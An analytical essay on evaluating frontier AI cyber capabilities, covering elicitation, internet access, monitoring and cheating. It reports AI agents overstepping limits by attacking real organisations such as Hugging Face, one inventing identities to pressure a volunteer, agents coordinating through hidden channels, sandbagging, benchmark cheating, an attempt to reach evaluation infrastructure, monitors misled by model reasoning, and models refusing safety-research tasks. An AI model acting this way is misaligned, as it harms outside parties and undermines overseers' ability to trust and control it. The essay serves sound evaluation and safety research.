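A model with no filters can still score below its real ability if, for example, evaluators give it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few tokens. This is called under-elicitation. An attacker who prepares more carefully would then get more out of the model than the evaluators predicted.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Elicitation methods include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

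AISI drew up the protocol, a checklist, because its teams' methods were inconsistent and often did not transfer from one model or task to another. Researchers must first establish a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a pilot. They must develop a method on different tasks from those used to score it, since a prompt tuned on the test questions would make the model look better than it is. They also record the methods that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them. Other items include fixing major failures in the scaffold, checking that the agent uses its tools properly and trying the prompting techniques that might help. AISI treats some of these items as evolving norms.

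The protocol also raises the question of which attackers the test should represent. Attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing budget, and few could match a government institute. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises under-elicitation and also matches the capabilities of likely misusers. These requirements can conflict, because a score achieved after a month of expert tuning shows what a state might do with the model but is much weaker evidence of what a teenager with a subscription could do.

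Evaluators rarely put equal effort into every model. When AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, it did no special tuning for the open models and said it had probably underestimated them slightly. The gap it reported may therefore be a little too wide.

### When the model holds back

Better tools and prompts may not help if the model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer that trusted the low score could release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Below-Chance Blindness* summarises earlier findings that models can underperform selectively when instructed to, that some do so as part of spontaneous scheming, and that injecting random noise into a model has recovered hidden ability.

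*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tests a way to catch sandbagging from the answers alone, borrowed from tests psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 two-choice questions will get about 50 right by guessing. The chance of getting 30 or fewer is about 1 in 25,000, so a person who scores 30 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But small language models told to do badly tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks the first option scores close to chance, so the method misses it.

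The method would be of little use in a cyber range anyway. An agent that fails to reach the goal scores zero, the lowest possible score, whether it was unable or unwilling, so evaluators have to look for other signs. Charnock and colleagues suggest that access to the chain of thought can help separate refusals and apparent underperformance from a true limit, although a model that conceals its ability might also leave its reasons out of it.

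*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used a contest between two teams to test how well sandbagging can be detected. A red team trained five models. Some would underperform under certain conditions, and the others were decoys that kept their full ability but were meant to confuse the investigators. A blue team then tried to tell them apart. According to the paper, current models are unlikely to be able to sandbag without being caught by basic monitoring, but this may change. The paper also notes that the deception could start with a bad actor who trains a model to fail its safety tests on purpose.

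Even with the classifier switched off, a model can hide an ability it has, but it can't complete an attack it is incapable of. A low score from an unfiltered model is therefore still weaker evidence of what it can do than a high score.

### Models whose weights are public

The objection that nobody can use the tested version mostly doesn't apply to open-weight models. AISI notes that classifiers, monitoring and bans work only while the developer controls access. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up that control. The published model keeps its refusal training, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but added that this resistance is no guarantee, because users who run the model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards.

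In July 2026, Kimi K3's safeguards failed to prevent offensive work even before Moonshot had published the weights. AISI and CAISI compared it with American models whose system-level safeguards they had switched off. This made the test a fair comparison of ability, but a less fair one of what a member of the public could do with each model, because the public versions of the American models have those safeguards on. An attacker without vetted access might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall ability is less certain than those for the other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

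TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the weights under a licence that permits modification and distribution. With 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), the model needs far more hardware than most people own, so many users will reach it through a hosting company. That company could add its own filters, but an attacker doesn't have to choose one that does.

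Another reason to test closed models without filters is that their abilities suggest what open-weight models will soon be able to do. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on cyber ranges. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If they do, and the lag stays the same, open models with similar abilities and no dependable filters would arrive between August and November 2026, giving defenders until then to prepare.

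Price is unlikely to deter attackers. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker on the ranges, but it performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks. On the tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

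## Why models are given internet access and how it affects results

Evaluators who disable the safety filters must also decide what the agent's machine can connect to. Many tests, including most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, allow no outside connection. Published tests also use four other arrangements, which reports of the 2026 incidents often fail to distinguish.

With open access, evaluators deliberately connect the agent to the live internet. AISI did this in its July 2026 test and says this had been common practice in evaluations of the most advanced models.

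An agent with restricted access can reach only approved services, such as a store of software packages (ready-made code that programs depend on). AISI already controlled network access closely in its other evaluations, so the open connection on its cyber ranges was an exception.

Internet access is accidental when evaluators mean to close the connection but leave it open. This happened in tests that Irregular ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that a testing error at Meta had the same effect. Evaluators who don't know about a connection have no reason to watch it, and they may have told the model that it doesn't exist.

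Developers can give an agent a simulated internet instead of live access. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web. In some of its own tests, Anthropic has a second language model invent the response to every action the agent takes.

The Hugging Face break-in fits none of these descriptions. OpenAI had closed the environment, and its models found a way out.

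### The case for open access

AISI says it connects agents to the internet to test them under conditions that reflect what a capable human attacker, who would have internet access, could do. The agents also need to download tools for the task.

Evaluators give models internet access to improve elicitation. People who attack computer systems constantly look things up, such as the manual for an unfamiliar program or the meaning of an error message. An agent that can't do this may be under-elicited.

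The need for tools is the weaker reason for internet access, because evaluators can install common tools in advance or offer them through an approved store. They can't predict every tool an agent will need, though, and a narrow selection may push it towards the methods they expected.

The comparison with a human attacker is stronger, but it has limits when the target is fictional. Someone attacking a real company can research its staff and suppliers online, while an agent attacking a fictional one has no real information to find and may come across a real company with the same name. This happened in one of Irregular's tests, where the fictional target shared its name with an active website.

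Evaluators could measure how much internet access improves a model's scores by running the same tasks with and without it. If the scores barely differed, evaluators would have little reason to accept the drawbacks of giving access.

### When a pass measures search

One drawback of internet access is that the agent may find the answer online. CAISI calls this solution contamination, which it defines as solving a task with information beyond what the evaluators intended and what would be available in the real setting they are trying to imitate.

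The second half of that definition explains why some searches are legitimate. If a company runs software with a well-known flaw, a real attacker would search for information about the flaw, and an agent that does the same shows a useful skill. But no attacker can find a step-by-step solution to a break-in that nobody has yet carried out. Competitors often post solutions to past competition exercises online, and an agent that copies a flag from one of these has shown only that it can search the web.

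Restricted access doesn't always prevent this. CAISI also ran SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair old faults in real open-source software, whose code anyone can read. It allowed internet access so that agents could install packages they needed. In two cases, OpenAI's o3 model used this access to get a newer version of the software, in which the fault was already fixed, and read the repair.

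Solution contamination occurs when an agent finds a task's answer during the test, unlike training contamination, in which the model has already seen the test material during training. An agent with internet access can look up the answer even if the task was published after the model's training ended. An agent can also find the answer offline if the builders leave it in the test environment. CAISI discovered that it had accidentally included a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could read.

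A few such cases can distort a comparison. On a 40-task benchmark with one attempt per task, a single looked-up answer adds 2.5 percentage points to the pass rate, nearly as much as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks. The error may also favour newer models, and an evaluator who missed it could mistake their improved searching for hacking skill. The only models CAISI found solving Cybench tasks this way were o3 and GPT-5, which were among the more capable it examined, and GPT-5 succeeded more often.

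Evaluators detect lookups mainly by reading transcripts. CAISI had people confirm each run that its transcript-search tool flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch cases the tool misses. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a similar monitor. To estimate how many cases it misses, AISI tested it on examples of cheating that staff had already found by hand. AISI also reviews transcripts manually before publishing capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

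If evaluators catch a model looking up the answer online, counting the run as a success would be wrong, but counting it as a failure could understate the ability of a model that would have solved the task unaided. Rerunning the task offline would show whether the model can solve it without the lookup.

Prevention is more reliable where it is possible. Evaluators can keep their tasks private, remove answers from the environment or disable internet access. They can also choose targets that have no solution yet, as Irregular does with current products.

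Internet access can also let one run influence another. In AISI's July test, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that an agent running another company's model had left in public.

This undermines the test's statistics as well as its security. The Wilson intervals given earlier for The Last Ones assume that runs are independent. If later agents can build on the work of earlier ones, ten runs provide less evidence than ten independent runs would, and a model's score depends partly on which models ran before it. The same problem can occur when internet access is restricted. According to Scientific American, the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in had used the company's internal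 package store as a message board for weeks.

### People who never agreed to take part

Internet access also puts people outside the test at risk. A human security tester normally gets the owner's permission before attacking a system. An agent with an open connection that goes out of scope can reach people and organisations that have not given permission and do not know about the test.

The outside parties involved in AISI's test included the volunteers who maintain an open-source project. In Anthropic's incidents, they included a security company that had installed a malicious package published by Mythos 5. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

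Such behaviour can be rare and still occur regularly because evaluators run so many tests. Anthropic's first review found that 6 of 141,006 runs involved unauthorised access to real organisations, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, another 100,000 runs would be expected to produce about four more. AISI's rate was about 1 in 12, but the two figures are not comparable because Anthropic reviewed many kinds of evaluation, while AISI ran one difficult task with the internet connection deliberately open. Anthropic also notes that cyber evaluations encourage models to persist and find ways round obstacles, so a rate from ordinary use would probably underestimate the risk in these evaluations.

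AISI found no evidence that its agents caused real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful. One maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure environment.

### Telling a model that it has no internet

In Irregular's tests, the agent had an open internet connection, but Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. If that had been true, everything the agent could reach would have been part of the exercise.

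If an agent comes across a company's website under these instructions, either the evaluators are wrong about the network or they built the website. A realistic appearance does little to show which is true, because people who build cyber ranges add realistic details on purpose.

An agent told that it is in a simulation could reasonably dismiss the first few signs that a target is real. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the evaluators are wrong, and then sees something twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds of a real connection rise from 1:99 to 2:99, so the probability is still only about 2%. The agent would need evidence 99 times as likely on the real internet before the two explanations became equally probable.

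They don't excuse ignoring a long series of such signs. Anthropic at first called its models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable, but later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. One of the models, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway.

Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions rather than claims about the environment. It gives the example of writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, which would make the claim false. It also makes the result easier to interpret, because an agent that uses the connection has broken a rule regardless of what it believed about the network.

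AISI had the opposite problem: it allowed internet use but set no rules for it. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* quotes a prompt that gave agents a reason to go online by telling them how to install new packages if they needed them. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, told the publication that the agents had clearly gone beyond the assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions". AISI thinks clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. Schneier agrees that they might have helped, but doubts that better wording can solve the problem in general, because models are poor at understanding context.

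### Whether open access was reasonable

Some observers said online that AISI should obviously not have connected the models to the open internet, especially after the Hugging Face break-in. The dates support them, since OpenAI disclosed that break-in on July 21 and AISI's agents began their out-of-scope activity on July 25. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

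Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their operators, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice". But he said that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), objects to how people have grouped the incidents, since they involved different failures. In his view, the tests all lacked monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said.

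Hobbhahn and Martin therefore agree about the main failure, and neither is quoted as opposing open access in itself. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, is more concerned with the people who set up the tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. She thinks calling this an AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made it possible, and that the more immediate danger comes from people who give capable agents the tools and access to cause harm. By that standard, an evaluator who gives an agent internet access is responsible for much of what it does, even if it exceeds its instructions.

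Schneier defends AISI by arguing that attackers will use these models, so defenders need to know what the models can do. This is a good argument for testing offensive ability, but it doesn't follow that the test has to include the open internet, and AISI's critics could accept the whole argument.

The case for live monitoring is stronger. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the activity began. Staff stopped every run within an hour of seeing the alert. Someone watching the runs live could probably have intervened much sooner.

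Monitoring does not always work, however. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on transcripts of its own incidents, those that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour. A different set, which reviews the chain of thought afterwards, missed the attack in the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

AISI's decision to give its agents internet access is therefore easier to defend than its decision not to monitor them live. Still, the access needed a better justification than making tools easy to download, since restricted access could have met most of that need.

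### What changed after July 2026

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It now requires staff to justify internet access, which used to be the default on its cyber ranges. It also promised tighter network controls, monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run, and a review of how it designs its tests.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) reports that the institute has made these changes with NCSC support and can resume most of its evaluations. It calls this the first phase of the work.

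Under Anthropic's August 31 rules for outside testers, which its own staff also follow, the agent has no internet access by default, and evaluators must verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs access, Anthropic will work with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This makes open access conditional on good monitoring, which is close to Martin's position. Anthropic's own monitor also blocks attempts to escape the test environment before they take effect.

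In October, OpenAI went further and announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), its reasons were the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* applies the stronger containment to internal evaluations as well as training, and notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training.

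OpenAI followed this on November 18 with *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement on how it contains and monitors models from training to release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises the rules for research. Training takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt the output of models in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

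The automatic stop matters because a model may reach the internet even when evaluators have closed its connection. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack its containment, the models found new paths to the internet. Evaluators who report that a test was offline should therefore also report how they checked.

A stored copy of the web avoids some of these problems, since an agent can read it without contacting anyone. It also stays the same between runs, which makes comparisons fairer. But it can contain published solutions unless the evaluators remove them, and it can't fully reproduce live services that respond to what an agent does.

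These changes also make it harder to compare new scores with old ones. If a model scores lower offline because it lacks a tool that any attacker could download, the test underestimates its ability. If it scores lower because it can no longer look up the answer, the offline score is more accurate.

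## Capability, propensity and safeguards as separate measurements

A score from a run with the filters off, online or offline, estimates capability. Evaluators need other tests to learn what a model does unasked and how well a released product resists misuse.

Capability is the highest probability of success that any elicitation method achieves when evaluators tell the model to try:

capability = max over methods e of P(success | told to try, method e)

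A method here means the whole set-up, including the tools, prompts and token budget. The definition resembles a philosophical account that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises, in which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

Evaluators can't try every method. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that they therefore cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do. Training the model on human demonstrations of the task may not reveal its full ability either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do better with strategies no human would use.

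The best result is therefore a minimum estimate of the model's capability, provided that luck has not inflated it. Suppose ten prompting methods each have a true success rate of 20%, and evaluators run each one ten times. The best of the ten would score about 41% on average by chance alone. Evaluators can correct for this by running the winning method again and reporting only the new result.

Propensity is the probability that a model takes an action in a stated situation when nobody requested it:

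propensity = P(action | situation, action not requested)

A model's propensity to attack depends on the situation, including the system prompt and other instructions, the tools and any obstacles. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes using system prompts to shift models along a scale from −3 to +3 on traits of this kind.

Safeguard effectiveness is the probability that a released product's protections stop a harmful attempt:

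safeguard effectiveness = P(stopped | harmful attempt on the released product)

This figure depends on who is making the attempt and how much effort they put in.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares capability and propensity to the fragility of a glass, which people measure by how hard a blow it takes to break the glass. To measure capability, an evaluator would make the task harder, such as by lengthening the chain of exploits, and record how the success rate changes. To measure propensity, the evaluator would change the incentives, such as how justified the prompt makes the action sound or whether anyone seems to be watching. By this standard, an average score on a fixed set of tasks measures neither. AISI's time horizons come closer to measuring capability, because they relate success to the length of the task. But Voudouris and colleagues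 acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features of a cybersecurity task determine how well a model does.

### How two kinds of test became three

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed separate tests for whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it had the propensity to do so, a distinction on which later work has built. It called the second group "alignment evaluations", a term researchers had used since at least December 2021, according to *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*. The 2023 paper also suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. A developer would then need strong evidence from alignment evaluations before releasing it.

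Shevlane and colleagues counted resistance to malicious users as part of alignment. Apollo Research similarly described GPT-3.5's polite refusals as a propensity not to produce harmful content, since jailbreaks showed that the model could produce it. Treating a safeguard as a propensity makes sense for refusals, which come from the model's own training, but less sense for a cyber classifier, which a developer can switch off without changing the model. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing models both with and without such filters.

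UK AISI now tests models' capabilities, propensities and safeguards. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats safeguards as a separate subject from capabilities. Its alignment evaluations, also separate, test propensity. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes what models can do from whether they will misbehave when they have the opportunity, and calls the second a significantly harder scientific problem.

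In these alignment evaluations, the model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. Evaluators give it safety research tasks, some of which would limit the autonomy of future models, and check whether it sabotages them. They don't ask it to attack anything. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a version with 297 scenarios. AISI found no unprompted sabotage by Claude Mythos Preview, which had just set a record on AISI's cyber ranges, or by the three other Claude models it tested. But the models could reliably tell these scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would have outside a test.

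There is also some experimental support for measuring capability and propensity separately. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, note that more ability generally helps with a task, while either too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. They model the chance of success as

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the strength of the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what suits the task, a sets how sharply success falls off outside those limits, A is a scaling factor, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Removing the upper limit turns this into a standard formula for capability. Persistence in a cyber range probably follows the same pattern, since an agent with too little gives up early and one with too much may go out of scope.

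Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four traits, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. They used easy questions so that lack of ability would not affect the answers. Propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and combining propensity with capability predicted results better than either alone. None of the four traits involved attacking computers, so the study supports the method more than any claim about cyber risk.

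### Combining the measurements

To estimate the risk from misuse, evaluators need the number of attempts, the share that safeguards stop, and the success rate of the rest. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a product has a million users, and one user in 10,000 tries to carry out a serious cyberattack with it each year, for a total of 100 attempts. The safeguards stop 95% of these attempts, and the model succeeds in 30% of attempts when nothing blocks it. The expected number of successful attacks is then 100 × 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 a year.

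That calculation assumes that the attackers who get past the safeguards are no more skilled than the rest. Suppose that 90 of the attempts come from novices, whom the safeguards stop 99% of the time and who would succeed 25% of the time without them. The other ten come from experts, whom the safeguards stop only 59% of the time and who would succeed 75% of the time without them. The safeguards still stop 95% of attempts overall, and the average success rate without them is still 30%. But the novices account for about 0.2 successful attacks and the experts for about 3.1, for an expected total of 3.3, more than twice the original estimate.

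| Invented example | Attempts | Stopped by safeguards | Success rate if not stopped | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attackers alike | 100 | 95% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Novices | 90 | 99% | 25% | 0.2 |
| Experts | 10 | 59% | 75% | 3.1 |

Attackers can also try again. If each try had an independent 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting past them at least once. Safeguards that stop 95% of individual requests might therefore stop far fewer than 95% of determined attackers.

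Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring how much effort the safeguards impose. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team (people paid to get past the protections) tries to make the safeguarded product fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each person gets fulfilled for the time spent. A separate team tests how long it takes to get around an account ban. The developer adds that time to the results and compares the total with the time a novice would be willing to spend.

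The number of attempts depends on the safeguards, because some people give up or never start if misuse takes too long. It probably depends on capability too, since a more capable model is more attractive to attackers. Clymer and colleagues also subtract the harm that attackers would have caused without the product. Their method relies partly on expert surveys to estimate how much time attackers would spend, so the final figure could be wrong even if the red team's results are accurate.

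A model that attacks without being asked adds a different risk, because the number of attempts depends on the model's propensity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents carry out a million ordinary runs and start an unrequested attack in one of every 50,000, or 20 attacks in total. If monitoring stops 80% of them and 30% of the rest succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is 1.2.

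Capability and propensity may not be independent. AISI warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when it is confident of success. Such a model's propensity to sabotage would rise with its capability, so a low rate measured on an earlier, weaker version would be falsely reassuring.

### Hard cases

A model that refuses a task in a capability test scores zero on it. The refusal is evidence about refusal training, which is one of the safeguards, and not evidence that the model lacks the ability. It also doesn't show a propensity in the sense used here, because the evaluators requested the attack.

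AISI reports refusals separately from sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by four models, but two of them frequently refused safety research tasks, citing concerns such as involvement in their own training. Refusals also leave evaluators with fewer useful runs. If a model took part in 100 runs and sabotaged none, its true sabotage rate would probably be below about 3%. If it refused 40 of those runs, the other 60 would show only that the rate is probably below about 5%.

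When evaluators tell an agent to attack practice machines and it does so using permitted methods, the run provides evidence of its capability but not of its propensity. If the evaluators left the agent's refusal training in place, the run also shows that the training did not stop an attack presented as an exercise.

If an agent attacks a machine outside the scope during a run designed to measure capability, the attack is evidence of propensity. If the attack succeeds, it also shows that the model had the necessary skill. One such attack proves that the probability of this behavior in that situation is above zero, but to estimate the rate, evaluators also need to count the runs in which the agent could have done the same and didn't.

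AISI's definition of cheating depends on the task's scope and rules, so it is hard to apply when the prompt states neither. CAISI instead defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its builders set it up, in a way that invalidates the measurement. This covers cases in which the agent broke no explicit rule, and CAISI doesn't try to judge what the model understood. An agent can therefore cheat by CAISI's definition without showing any willingness to disobey.

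Some actions can still be informative when a task has no stated scope. An agent that scans a neighbouring machine could have misunderstood the task. Misunderstanding is a much less likely explanation when an agent invents identities to pressure a volunteer, as one did in AISI's July test, because people generally know that this is wrong without a written rule. CAISI recommends putting clear rules in task prompts, which would remove much of this uncertainty.

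Finally, a model may never misbehave simply because it lacks the skill to. In an invented example, a model chooses to attack in 20% of runs but completes only 1% of those attacks. Evaluators who counted only completed attacks would see one in every 500 runs. If the model's successor chose to attack just as often but completed half of its attacks, they would see one in every ten runs and might conclude that the new model was far more aggressive.

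Evaluators can avoid this by measuring the choice separately from the ability to carry it out. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag et al., 2026) gave models simulated access to powerful capabilities, so a model could choose a dangerous action even if it couldn't perform it unaided. Models frequently chose the high-risk tools under pressures such as scarce resources. But choosing between labelled tools is much simpler than planning an attack, and a weak model might never have thought of the dangerous option on its own.

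*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tests how closely choices predict actions. The model first gives an answer that commits it to causing harm or declining. It then uses one of two tools, one of which carries out the harm. The researchers sometimes inserted the answer themselves. After an inserted harmful answer, the model took the harmful action 98.1% of the time, and after an inserted refusal it did so 3.4% of the time. If w is the probability that the model chooses harm, then

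P(harmful action) = 0.981w + 0.034(1 − w)

In this experiment, the choice almost entirely determined the action because carrying it out took only one tool call. On a cyber range, where an attack takes many difficult steps, the first figure would be much lower for most models. The result also may not apply to agents that can act freely.

### Does an order to attack prime the model?

When evaluators order an attack with the filters off, a model that would never attack unprompted and one that often would are both likely to comply. Evaluators therefore learn little from compliance about whether a model would attack unprompted. They learn more from an unrequested step outside the scope, because a model inclined to attack is more likely to take one.

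One objection is that the assignment has already primed the model. By the time an agent goes out of scope, it may have spent hours reading and writing about breaking into computers, and it may treat the next machine as more of the same work. Its behaviour might then show the effect of the assignment and very little about the model.

UK AISI has tested a related kind of priming. In its continuation evaluations, the model takes over a task whose history already contains reasoning and actions intended to sabotage the research, and evaluators check whether it corrects the problem or carries on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.6, although none of them had started sabotage unprompted. This supports the objection, since the history apparently changed what the models did. UK AISI describes this evidence as less direct.

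Priming made misbehaviour more likely, but Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage, and even Mythos Preview usually didn't. AISI points out that one model could inherit another's work in a real research environment, so primed situations could arise outside tests.

Researchers have had a similar argument about an Anthropic study of blackmail by AI models. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes one researcher who denied that the scenarios had told the model to blackmail anyone, because the model could always decide that the action was harmful and "accept being replaced." This shows that the scenario did not force the model to act, but not how strongly it encouraged blackmail.

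The better reply to the objection is that propensity always depends on the situation, which can include an order to attack. Security companies do give agents such orders. A model ordered to break into a practice network has also not been ordered to deceive a stranger. AISI's July runs therefore provide some evidence of how a model behaves during offensive work, but the objection still holds against using them to predict behaviour in ordinary office work or programming.

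Evaluators could measure how much an order to attack makes agents go out of scope. They could put the same model in the same network, with the same obstacles and connections, and ask half of the agents to attack a machine and half to repair one. If both groups went out of scope equally often, the order to attack would not be the main cause.

### The Hugging Face attack

The day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the research organisation Epoch AI argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the models' ability to do this should not have surprised people. The attack required at least three previously unknown flaws, according to Epoch AI, but earlier results had already shown leading models finding flaws in real software, building working exploits and chaining them together. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could also consistently take over one of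 AISI's simulated company networks, in attacks that would take human experts several working days.

This argument is convincing about capability, although Epoch AI acknowledges that the exact details would have been hard to predict. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend on its cyber capabilities index, so anyone relying on older models' results could reasonably have been surprised. GPT-5.6 Sol's later failures on Zero Energy don't undermine the argument, because a model can fail most hard challenges and still break into one real company, especially if many agents work together.

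The models' high scores on these tests did not show that they would attack an outside company to cheat on a benchmark. Epoch AI calls their choice to do so very important and treats it as separate from their ability.

There had been some warning about that choice as well. Epoch AI's evidence that such attacks were possible includes an earlier AISI test in which a model accidentally received an impossible task and tried to get into the evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed and nobody had asked the model to make it, so it is better evidence of propensity than of capability.

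To learn more about the choice, investigators had to look at what the agents did and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices trying to understand the agents' behaviour independently.

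## When a model reaches the objective by breaking the rules

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better score on a benchmark. Most cheating is much more ordinary, such as looking up a published solution or searching the test software for the answer.

When an agent cheats successfully, it gets credit for a task it didn't solve, which inflates its capability score. Even a failed attempt is evidence of the model's propensity to cheat, because nobody asked it to. Evaluators therefore need to count successful cheating separately from attempts. In CAISI's logs, cheating produced a pass at least 0.1% to 4.8% of the time, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. CAISI found that attempts were much more common. On Cybench, every model it examined tried to guess a flag at least once, and no guess was right.

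A pass/fail result doesn't show any of this. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe cheating as a threat to internal validity, meaning that the score no longer measures the ability it is supposed to. They argue that better benchmarks alone can't solve the problem, because designers won't anticipate every shortcut.

### AISI's count of attempts

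In July 2026, AISI published a study of cheating on its flag-finding tasks. AISI counted out-of-scope or forbidden shortcuts as cheating, and did not prompt any model to take them. The study does not cover the runs in which agents reached real people and organisations.

All five models cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* confirms that each model had 475 runs. The other counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

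| Model | Runs with detected cheating, of 475 | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 11.3–17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 9.9–15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 8.8–14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 6.8–12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.6% |

The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the differences between neighbouring models in the table could easily be due to chance. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they assume that the runs are independent. AISI may have run each task five times, since its narrow suite had 95 tasks that spring and five attempts at each would give exactly 475 runs. If so, a loophole in one task could have produced several of the cheating runs.

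AISI's transcript monitor labelled each run and each action within it. The monitor misses some cheating, so AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds. If it missed one in five cheating runs, for example, GPT-5.4's true cheating rate would be 17.6%. False alarms would raise the measured rates, and AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce them.

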